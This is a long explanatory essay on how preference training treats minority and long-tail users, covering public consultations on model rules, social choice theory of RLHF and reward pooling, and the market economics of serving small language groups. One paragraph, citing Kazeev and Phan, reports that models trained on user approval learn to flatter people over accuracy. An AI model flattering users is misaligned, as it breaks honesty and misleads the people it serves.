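Preference training usually rewards one answer to a request above the others, even though more than one may be right. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent might say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how often Malaysians find several answers acceptable.

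The researchers took topics from Malaysian online discussions and used a language model to turn them into requests about matters such as religion, language and work. Three models each answered every request. Three participants then marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. The researchers chose 44 participants from 53 volunteers but kept only 20 after removing incomplete and unusable work. The 20 included Malay, Chinese and Indian Malaysians and members of several indigenous groups from Sabah and Sarawak.

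For 85 of the 107 remaining requests (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted more than one answer. A developer who kept only the most widely accepted answer would have discarded others that also had majority support. Chua and colleagues conclude that the usual method of combining ratings records which answer wins but not the range of answers people consider valid.

The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the requests would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The figure shows that people are often content with several answers, but it doesn't show that the discarded answers reflect the views of particular communities.

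The written reasons are better evidence of that. For a request about a village proverb, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle cultural invitation rather than an insult. A model that gave only the practical advice would still have satisfied all three. Every participant likewise accepted the winning answer in the other three examples that Chua and colleagues describe. Losing an alternative harms a minority mainly when its members reject the winning answer, and the 79% doesn't measure how often that happens. Chua and colleagues also assigned participants to requests at random, so a question that matters in Sabah may never have reached anyone from there.

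### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Developers can ignore survey results. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model on principles that members of the public had proposed. The team, from Anthropic and the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project, used Anthropic's Constitutional AI method and called the list of principles a constitution.

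A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not cover race, so the sample may not have matched the population in that respect. The researchers screened out people who had neither read nor talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably removed some of the people whose needs AI companies know least about.

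Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants generally had to vote on 30 before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then deleted duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything.

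They did not choose among the 275 by counting votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers gave each statement *s* a score for what they call group-aware consensus:

*C*(*s*) = P(agree with *s* | group A) × P(agree with *s* | group B)

Each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included, so either group could block a statement that the other liked. For example, if the groups are equally large and 99% of group A but only 70% of group B agree, the statement scores 0.69 and fails, even though about 85% of participants support it.

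This protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a separate group. Suppose group A has 500 members, and 20 of them are blind and reject a statement that the other 480 support. Agreement in the group is still 96%, so the statement will probably pass. Many long-tail users would be in the same position.

The researchers kept the public's top 95 ideas partly for convenience. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and matching that number would make the two lists comparable and the training likely to work. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

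About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on answers that are easy to understand. It also included a principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's version did not specifically address. So a general consultation can bring up a minority's needs, at least when most other participants sympathise with them.

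To see what difference this made, the researchers trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions. The models did about equally well on exam questions and school mathematics. The one with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. American raters found the two models equally helpful but judged the one with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

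The researchers also ran OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' test based on American surveys. The model with the public's constitution scored slightly lower than the other model, by two to three points, on resemblance to every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion. Participants had asked for impartiality, so they may have been happy with the result. But it shows that rules written by a representative group do not necessarily produce a model with representative opinions.

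Participants had real influence on this model because the formula turned their votes into rules. The researchers still decided whom to ask, which statements to delete, how many to keep and how to word them. No principle could have given the model a skill it lacked, such as writing polite Javanese. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for attempts to involve the public in Constitutional AI, they found only this one, whose participants were all American.

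### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya, with around a third living in the United States. Participants could explain their views in their own language but had to be able to read English, which rules out many of the people whom models serve worst.

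OpenAI selected invented requests on sensitive subjects and showed each participant between 5 and 20 of them. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Model Spec or vote on it. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

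The 80% figure may overstate how much participants would approve of the Model Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have ranked popular answers highly regardless of the Model Spec's content.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher worked more slowly but noticed subtler points, for instance that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

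OpenAI's staff made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest as undesirable or impractical. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the announcement, gives examples. OpenAI adopted a clarification that a model may write political content for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI already favoured in principle but postponed until it had better safeguards.

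OpenAI's decision to concentrate on preferences that participants shared probably mattered more for underrepresented users than these refusals did. The company recognised that disagreements among participants may reflect cultural differences that no single default can accommodate, but it left those disagreements for later research. It also did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

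OpenAI returned to the disagreements in January 2026, when it released about 15,000 criteria for answers to 986 of the requests (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). Participants wrote some of the criteria and rated others that the researchers supplied. The full dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

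For example, the shortening removed two criteria for a request about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. One was that the answer should include the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice. The other was that it should stick to economics and leave out moral or religious commentary. The short version does include an instruction to mention how polygyny affects gender equality, a concern the person asking may not share.

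To test the criteria, the researchers had 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones rank fresh answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores on the criteria, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking in about 75% of comparisons. An average is easier to predict partly because it smooths out careless choices, but it also hides real differences in taste. A model built to match the average could therefore please the group as a whole while often giving individuals an answer they like less.

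### Whether acting on the answers helps

Surveys and consultations record what people say they want. A developer could adopt a suggestion that a Javanese speaker made in a consultation, and the model could still write that person a rude letter. To learn whether acting on people's answers makes a model serve them better, researchers would have to give those people the changed model and compare it with the old one. Huang and colleagues came closest, but they tested their model on standard English questions and with American raters, who did not find it more helpful. Chua and colleagues did not train a model.

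People's wishes also change, so a consultation can go out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that acts on its estimate of the user's values. When the assistants updated their estimates too slowly, users stayed attached to values that no longer suited their circumstances. The simulation assumes that assistants pull people towards their earlier values, so it isn't evidence that they do, but it illustrates a risk of training a model on one round of answers and leaving it unchanged for years.

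### How much power participants have

A consultation can also do harm if it mainly serves the company's image. In 2022 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation washing". *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers who do this benefit from people's involvement at the participants' expense, and use it to manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions.

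In 1969, the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein proposed judging such exercises by a ladder of participation, which rises from manipulation, through informing and consulting people, to partnership and finally citizen control. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Corbett, Denton and Erete applied this ladder to research on participatory AI in 2023 and found that most projects only informed or consulted participants and did not share control with them. Another review from that year, by Delgado and colleagues, found that participation usually comes after developers have made the main design decisions.

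More recent inventories also find little participation in the training of models. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 projects and found that people most often helped to define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it. In the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues reviewed, participants mostly helped to build datasets or monitor finished systems. The inventories may differ because Mushkani excluded projects whose participants had no documented way to influence decisions. In the projects Kim and colleagues reviewed, AI researchers or practitioners usually recruited the participants, and many left out details of how they did it, so nobody outside those projects can tell whom they missed.

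On Arnstein's ladder, OpenAI's exercise was a consultation, because participants gave opinions and employees decided what to do with them. Huang and colleagues gave participants more power by using a published formula to turn their votes into principles, but those principles applied only to a model built for an experiment. Whether OpenAI's exercise was also participation washing is debatable. OpenAI published its data, listed the weaknesses of its method and admitted that it had rejected popular ideas, which a company interested only in appearances might not have done. But it also says the work is meant to make its decisions more legitimate, which is a strong claim given that participants could neither make nor overturn those decisions.

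Even a company that wanted to share power would struggle to do so with a general-purpose model. Suresh and colleagues (2024), as described by Elmqvist and colleagues, argue that such models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit to how much meaningful control communities can have over them. A hospital that wants a tool for sorting patients knows which nurses and patients to ask, and can ask them about particular decisions. A company whose model writes code, poems and family letters for people all over the world can't identify everyone it affects, so it has to ask general questions, and an answer such as "be polite" doesn't specify which form of Javanese the model should use.

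Suresh and colleagues suggest adding a layer between the general model and its users, where people in a particular field could have more control. Elmqvist and colleagues likewise focus on systems that developers build on top of large models, because they think no community-based process can overcome the cost and scale of training one. Both approaches support part of the case for many models, since Javanese speakers, for example, might well control a version for Javanese correspondence. But if that version depends on a large company's base model, the company still decides what the base model learns and whether outsiders may adapt it.

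### The case for published rules and fixed limits

AI companies also have good reasons not to put all their rules to a vote. OpenAI gives several in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). When the rules are public, users can tell whether a behaviour is intended or a fault, and critics can object to specific rules. Explicit rules also make a model's behaviour more predictable, since a model usually has little information about a user's situation. With hundreds of models from different developers, people would have to find and compare hundreds of sets of rules, and the developers might not publish any.

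OpenAI also separates a few hard rules from a larger number of defaults. Users can't override the hard rules, which mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law. They can change most of the defaults, such as tone, format and the point of view a model writes from. People who disagree about how friendly a model should be therefore don't need to vote on it, because each can ask for something different. This works less well for people who don't know they can ask, or whose request the model can't fulfil.

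The proposal for tailored political content shows why a company might overrule its participants. They judged individual answers to individual requests. A person may reasonably want help with a message to undecided voters in one town, but a company also has to consider what happens when a campaign asks for a million such messages. OpenAI admits that it did not ask participants to weigh these wider effects. It could do so in a better consultation, so this is a reason to improve the questions as well as to keep the decision inside the company. At present, OpenAI's staff must approve all changes to the Model Spec.

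Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that some limits should hold whatever people prefer. People say they want accuracy but often reward answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their approval learns to flatter them. One PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. Kazeev and Phan also point to places where bribery is routine. A model that adapted fully to local preferences there would help people pay bribes.

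Kazeev and Phan propose that a model should solve the user's problem as competently as it can, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Within those limits, it should adapt to different languages, conventions and reasonable values. The widow's request for polite Javanese fits this proposal because it concerns language and manners and doesn't require anything false or illegal.

The PRISM replies suggest that a rule requiring accuracy would be popular, but people would still disagree about which sources to trust. A rule requiring models to obey the law could hurt minorities in countries that outlaw their religion or relationships. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem and would rather have a model decline to discuss a subject than repeat a falsehood a government demands. Declining would keep the model honest, but users who needed help with the subject still wouldn't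 get it.

Fixed limits can also protect a minority from other users. If most participants in a consultation wanted a model to spread lies about a small religious group, a rule that no majority can change would stop the model from doing so. This is a good argument for such rules, but not for letting one company write them alone. A legislature could set the same limits for every developer, whether there is one model or a thousand.

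## Theory: what is lost when many people's preferences are pooled

Whether a company or the public writes a model's rules, preference training has to turn many people's judgements into one set of scores. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups reach joint decisions, helps explain what happens to minority preferences when this happens. The standard method can almost eliminate an answer that a quarter of people prefer, and it can't distinguish mild preferences from strong ones. But these results concern uniform models, which give everyone the same answer, so they are weaker evidence for having many models than they may seem.

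### From comparisons to rewards

To turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score called its reward, *r*, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *x*. If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing. The developer trains the reward model to find the rewards that best predict the raters' recorded choices.

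The formula suits raters who share the same preferences but sometimes apply them inconsistently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, points out that developers also apply the formula to people who really disagree, and so treat their disagreement as random error around a common opinion.

Suppose that people ask for a letter to an uncle, and that a model can write an informal letter (A) or a formal one (B). In a group that makes up 80% of raters, people prefer the informal letter nine times in ten. In the other 20%, people prefer the formal letter nine times in ten. The pooled preference for A is

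0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and the difference in reward that fits it is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. Fitted to the larger group alone, the difference would be about 2.2 in favour of A, and fitted to the smaller group, 2.2 in favour of B. The pooled reward therefore understates what the larger group wants and gets the smaller group's preference backwards.

Many developers also collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. If three randomly chosen raters judge each pair of letters, the majority picks A about 83% of the time. This reduces the smaller group's influence on the data before the reward model is trained.

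### How training amplifies a majority

If the developer then trained the language model on these rewards alone, its best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time, even if raters had preferred it by only 51% to 49%. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the model as it was before preference training. The penalty is a weight β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If training reaches its mathematical optimum, then

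odds of A to B = odds in the starting model × exp([*r*(A) − *r*(B)] / β)

Suppose the starting model writes both letters equally often. With a penalty weight of 1, the trained model writes the informal letter 74% of the time, which matches the pooled preference. A weight of 0.1 raises the ratio 0.74/0.26 to the tenth power, which makes the informal letter about 35,000 times as likely as the formal one. The model then almost never writes the formal letter, even though 26% of the raters' choices favoured it.

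A weight of 0.1 is within the range developers typically use, which *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports as 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, the ratio in this example would have 46 digits.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse and stress the starting model's role in it. If the starting model writes the formal letter only 1% of the time, even a penalty weight of 1 and a reward model that reproduces the pooled preference perfectly will leave the formal letter at about 0.35%, far below 26%. In their tests with two small models, the starting model often put nearly all the probability on one answer in a pair, perhaps because the answers differed in length. Underrepresented users can therefore be disadvantaged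 in two ways, because their preferred answers are rare in the text the model learned from and the penalty then keeps the model close to that text.

In practice, training often stops before it reaches the optimum. This weakens the effect, so real models may be less lopsided than the formula suggests. But some have been nearly that lopsided. Xiao and colleagues note that the 2023 OpinionQA study often found over 99% of a model's probability on the dominant opinion.

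Developers can reduce the amplification. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model near its starting point. With the right settings, the model can in theory give answers in proportion to people's preferences. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, its answers became more varied, with less loss of quality than from making its word choice more random. The method worked best at a setting between the standard one and full proportionality. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with one designed to make the model's answers match the reward model's preferences. Their first version tended to produce meaningless text, but a corrected version reduced the mismatch by 29% in one model and 41% in another.

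Some amplification is useful. Raters disagreed in 37% of the comparisons in the data Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this disagreement was probably due to carelessness or chance. If 80% of raters spot a wrong answer and 20% miss it, a model shouldn't give the wrong answer 20% of the time.

Proportional answers also suit only some requests, such as those for a story or a range of opinions. The widow in Central Java needs a respectful letter every time. A model that wrote one for 26% of requests, whoever was asking, would usually fail her and would sometimes write too formally for informal families. Sometimes one answer can cover both needs. For the question about Malaysia's independence that Chua and colleagues discuss, a model could give both 1957 and 1963 and explain the difference.

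### Why one reward model cannot fit every group

Changing the penalty doesn't fix the pooled reward, which goes against the smaller group's preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model can't represent groups with different preferences without some mismatch.

Under the theory's assumptions, raters fall into a fixed number of groups, and each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features, which are limited in size. The number of ratings is unlimited, so none of the mismatch comes from having too few. At least one group *u* must have preferences that differ from those of the other groups.

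To measure what this group loses, they imagine a second model trained for *u* alone. They score both models by the group's own reward, less the penalty, and call the difference the alignment gap. According to the theorem,

gap(*u*) ≥ *c* × ε × (1 − η)

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, η is the group's share of the feedback, and *c* is a positive number that depends on the penalty weight and the features. The gap can't be zero, and its guaranteed minimum is larger for groups that are more distinctive or supply less of the feedback.

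The reason is that a reward model that minimises its errors learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the feedback. With two groups, ε is the difference between their preferences, which in the letter example is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The pooled preference for the informal letter is 0.74 and the smaller group's is 0.10, a difference of 0.64, which equals 0.8 × (1 − 0.2). Rewards that predict such different choices must differ, and a model trained on the wrong rewards will do worse by the smaller group's standards.

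The theorem also applies to the larger group, since its preference of 0.90 differs from 0.74. But the pooled reward only understates that group's preference, and strong training compensates for this. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the larger group's gap is nearly zero, while the smaller group's is about 2.2, which is the full difference in its own reward between the letter it wants and the one it gets.

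Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which may suggest more than they proved. The bound guarantees some loss, but *c* could be tiny, and the reward models that companies use are more complicated than a weighted sum of fixed features. Their tests show that the loss can be large. They used GPT-4 to imitate two kinds of rater and trained single reward models on different mixtures of the two groups. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted 70.4% of one group's choices. This fell to 42%, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large, while accuracy for the larger group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

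But different preferences don't always conflict. In another of their tests, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews. A review can be both positive and short, so a better uniform model could have pleased everyone. A training method that gave more weight to the smaller group did produce such reviews.

A shared reward model can fail people even when they all agree. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model built from a weighted sum of features sometimes ranks one answer above another even though every rater prefers the other. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and errors on an unusual kind of comparison may add little to the total error. The proof shows only that such cases exist, but it suggests a further risk for long-tail users, because if hardly any comparisons concern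 formal Javanese letters, a model can rank those letters badly while fitting everything else well.

### How strength of preference disappears

Pooling comparisons also discards information about how much people care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see, such as the rater's income. They proved that when there is hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers:

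Borda(A) = average, over the other answers X, of P(A over X)

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any reward. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by how often they win.

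Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to university. It could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families, but 80% of its users are well off and would rather read something else. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes the answer 1 point less useful to each of 80 well-off students and 10 points more useful to each of 20 poorer students. The students gain 120 points in total. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so the reward model learns to give the answer without it a higher score. It would do the same if each poorer student gained 1,000 points, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

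With only two answers, the Borda count amounts to majority rule. With more, it favours answers that many people find acceptable. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups who score summaries of different lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
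| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score and nobody likes it much, but it beats each of the others by two to one if people always pick the summary they score higher. If their choices instead vary randomly according to the Bradley–Terry formula, it still comes first but wins only 50.3% of its comparisons.

The result also depends on which answers are in the data. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer A to B, so A wins. The developer then adds C, a slightly clumsier version of B that everyone ranks just below it. A still beats both with 55%, so its Borda count is 0.55. B loses to A but always beats C, so its count is (0.45 + 1)/2, or about 0.73, and the minority's answer now comes first. Language models often reword the same answer, so near-copies like C are common in training data. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to give them less weight,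 though the developer then has to decide which answers count as similar. Shirali and colleagues studied 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys and found that changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of them and the winner for 136. Pooling can therefore favour a minority's answer, but for reasons that may have little to do with what people need.

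Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no statistical method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The comparisons look the same whether the 80% who would rather not read about the grant feel mildly or strongly about it. But the Borda count does rank answers by average benefit if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, as they might if the differences were only random error.

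Developers could learn more about people's preferences by collecting more data from each rater. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of people in a population, while one is not. If half of all raters pick A over B, everyone may be indifferent, or the population may be split into two opposed camps. Repeated choices by the same people help tell these cases apart. The time people take to decide may also show how strongly they feel.

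The practical loss may be modest in some cases. Shirali and colleagues trained reward models on chatbot answers judged by three invented types of user, who respectively preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model agreed with the true average preference in 89.6% of test cases. A model trained only on cases where all three types agreed reached 93.9%.

Giving strong preferences more weight can lead a developer to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against. People who knew the developer did this would also have a reason to exaggerate. Standard training has a related weakness, since people can sometimes gain under a Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

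### Total benefit and the worst-off group

Some later research is about how much total benefit pooling can lose. For example, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that standard training can settle at a point where giving some sources of feedback more weight would still make people better off overall. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning, an alternative that skips the reward model and searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote between them. When each rater contributes one anonymous comparison, no method has a better worst-case guarantee for total benefit than Nash learning. But it can still do nothing for a minority. In the letter example, the informal letter wins 74% of comparisons, so Nash learning without a penalty would choose it every time.

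Chakraborty and colleagues instead propose training the model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. They take this rule, called maximin, from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice. They sort raters into groups by their choices and train a reward model for each group. They then repeatedly adjust the language model in favour of the group with the lowest score.

The table below shows, for each approach, the chance that users get whichever of the two letters they would have picked. The calculation for the maximin rule leaves out the penalty.

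| Approach | Informal letters | Larger group (80%) | Smaller group (20%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, penalty weight 0.1 | almost 100% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Pooled reward, penalty weight 1 | 74% | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| Maximin rule, uniform model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Conditional model that knows the user's group | depends on the user | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The maximin rule raises the share of the smaller group who get the letter they want from 10% to 50%, but it lowers the larger group's share from 90% to 50%. Because the larger group has four times as many members, the share across all users falls from 74% to 50%. The rule ignores group size, so the outcome would be the same if the smaller group made up only 1% of users. The loss is much smaller when there is a good compromise, such as a film review that is both positive and short.

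*Projection Optimization* (2025) treats maximin as the extreme case of a family of rules. A developer could choose a milder rule from this family, one that gives the worst-off group extra weight but not complete priority.

Identifying the worst-off group is also hard. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices, but it could make another group look worst off. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards, such as the plain average, avoid this problem. To use maximin, a developer has to add an assumption about how to compare groups. One option is to measure how far each group's reward falls short of what it would get from the best model for that group, because the extra 5 then cancels out.

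The sorting procedure may group people incorrectly. Like the voting software in Anthropic's public consultation, the maximin rule protects a minority only if the procedure identifies it as a separate group, which is unlikely for many long-tail users.

### What the theorems imply about the number of models

These proofs usually assume that the model receives the request but not who is making it. Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem compares such a model with one that serves a single group. A conditional model, which also receives the user's group, can write informal letters for one group and formal letters for the other, and the theorem no longer guarantees any loss. A single set of weights is enough if it can learn to write both kinds of letter.

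Users can sometimes supply the missing information. If the widow asks for a formal letter, raters from both groups will probably agree that she should get one, so pooling their preferences does little harm. Pooling does the most damage when the user's needs aren't clear from the request.

Having several reward models is also different from having several language models. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes the neglect of minority groups to averaging during training and recommends that reward models preserve people's differences. It leaves testing on the data companies use to later work. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train a small set of reward models to represent different views. A developer could use these reward models with a single language model to offer users several answers, draft a statement that most people accept, or follow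 the preferences a user has stated.

Adding language models does not automatically solve the problem either. If software chooses among a hundred models based only on the request, everyone who types the same words has the same chance of getting each answer, so the combined system counts as a uniform model in these theorems.

There are still reasons to want a uniform model, including shared standards of truth and safety. Shirali and colleagues also point out that a developer may not be able to tell what type of user is asking. Adapting to each user can also reinforce what that person already believes.

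A conditional model needs more information about the current user, and more from past raters, than a uniform one does. Few people rate enough answers for a developer to train a separate reward model for each of them, so many methods learn a few shared dimensions of taste, such as formality or length, and estimate where each user stands on them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) finds that whether this can work depends on how diverse the users in the data are. If they all want roughly the same level of formality, the model can't learn that people differ on it.

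The mathematics also assumes that every group has given its judgements. If no rater can read polite Javanese, the widow's group has no share in the feedback, and giving a conditional model information about her won't reveal what she would prefer. A separate model for Javanese speakers would have the same problem until someone collected their judgements.

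## Theory: what market incentives and competition do for small groups

A conditional model, or a separate model for Javanese speakers, could avoid the losses from pooling everyone's preferences, but someone has to pay for it. Economic theory suggests that companies will neglect a group if it is expensive to serve and its members are few or poor. It also suggests that competition can protect users even when no company shares their aims. This protection fails when every company neglects the same need, and it depends on users being able to compare models, switch between them and pay.

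### How many users make a group worth serving

Much of the cost of serving a group is fixed, which means that it doesn't depend on how many people use the result. To make a model write good Javanese, a company has to collect text, hire raters and run tests, whether a thousand people will use it or a million. Let *F* be this fixed cost per year, and *m* the extra revenue that each user brings in a year, minus the cost of answering that user's requests. The company gains only if the number of users exceeds

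*n* = *F* / *m*

If serving a group costs $2 million a year and each user yields $5 a year, the company needs more than 400,000 users to make a profit. The table shows how this threshold changes with other hypothetical amounts.

| Situation | Fixed cost per year | Yield per user | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company improves its own model | $2 million | $5 | 400,000 |
| The same, for poorer users | $2 million | $1 | 2 million |
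| Small team adapts an open-weights model | $50,000 | $5 | 10,000 |
| The same, for poorer users | $50,000 | $1 | 50,000 |

A group of poor users must be larger to be worth serving, because its members can pay less and are worth less to advertisers. Their requests may also cost more to answer. Suppose a user pays $8 a year and answering their requests costs $3, which leaves $5 toward fixed costs. If the user's language takes twice as many tokens, answering costs $6 and leaves only $2, so the company needs a million users to cover $2 million in fixed costs. If users pay less than their answers cost, the company loses money however many users it has.

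Even a very large group can fall below the threshold, because *m* includes only revenue that the company wouldn't get otherwise. Most Javanese speakers, for example, also speak Indonesian. Someone who already uses a model in Indonesian may bring in almost no extra revenue when its Javanese improves.

Open weights lower the threshold because another company has already paid for the base model. A university, a government or a group of volunteers doesn't need to make a profit, so it only has to cover the $50,000. Costs can also fall for large companies when a model's Yoruba improves as a side effect of work for other customers, as seems to have happened in recent years.

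### Evidence from American radio

Economists have studied this problem in other markets. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, gives the example of someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota. A restaurant has fixed costs, so this person will find one only if enough other people in Fargo want Afghan food.

Waldfogel tested the idea on 246 American radio markets. Radio suits the question because running a station costs the same however many people listen. He found that listeners benefited from living near people who shared their tastes, but little or not at all from living near others. Markets with more Black residents had more stations aimed at Black listeners, while a larger white population did not increase the number of those stations and may have reduced it. He found similar patterns for Hispanic listeners and for age groups with very different tastes.

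Other people's choices can also take away something a minority already has. Waldfogel imagines fruit sellers who each need ten customers. Five people eat only apples, and five others prefer bananas but will buy apples, so an apple seller can stay in business. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, which leaves the apple seller with only five. The apple seller closes, and the people who eat only apples get nothing.

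A Javanese chatbot that relies on bilingual customers could fail in the same way. If a large company's model gets better in Indonesian, the bilingual customers may switch to it, and people who speak only Javanese would lose the service. Low fixed costs reduce this risk because a business can survive with fewer customers. Both fruit sellers, for example, would survive if each needed only one customer.

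It may be sensible to spend less on a smaller group, so a minority's having fewer products is not by itself evidence of unfairness. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) explains when the market does favour the majority. In its example, there is a majority of 1,000 people and a minority of 500, and everyone uses only products made for their own group. A group's first product attracts a quarter of its members, the second another eighth, the third a sixteenth, and so on. Each product costs 100 to make, each customer pays 1, and a group's customers divide equally among its products.

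The majority gets four products. Together they attract about 469 people, or 117 each, which covers each product's cost of 100. A fifth would bring the average down to 97, below that cost. The minority gets only one product, because two would attract just 94 people each. But the majority's fourth product adds only 31 new customers, since most of its customers come from the other three. A second product for the minority would add about 62 for the same cost, yet the market doesn't provide it.

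Berry and colleagues estimated that a planner who chose the radio stations that existed in 2005 would have to care two to three times as much about white listeners as about Black listeners, and 1.5 to 2 times as much about non-Hispanic listeners as about Hispanic listeners. They attribute this to fixed costs and differences in taste, which can produce such gaps without any hostility towards minorities.

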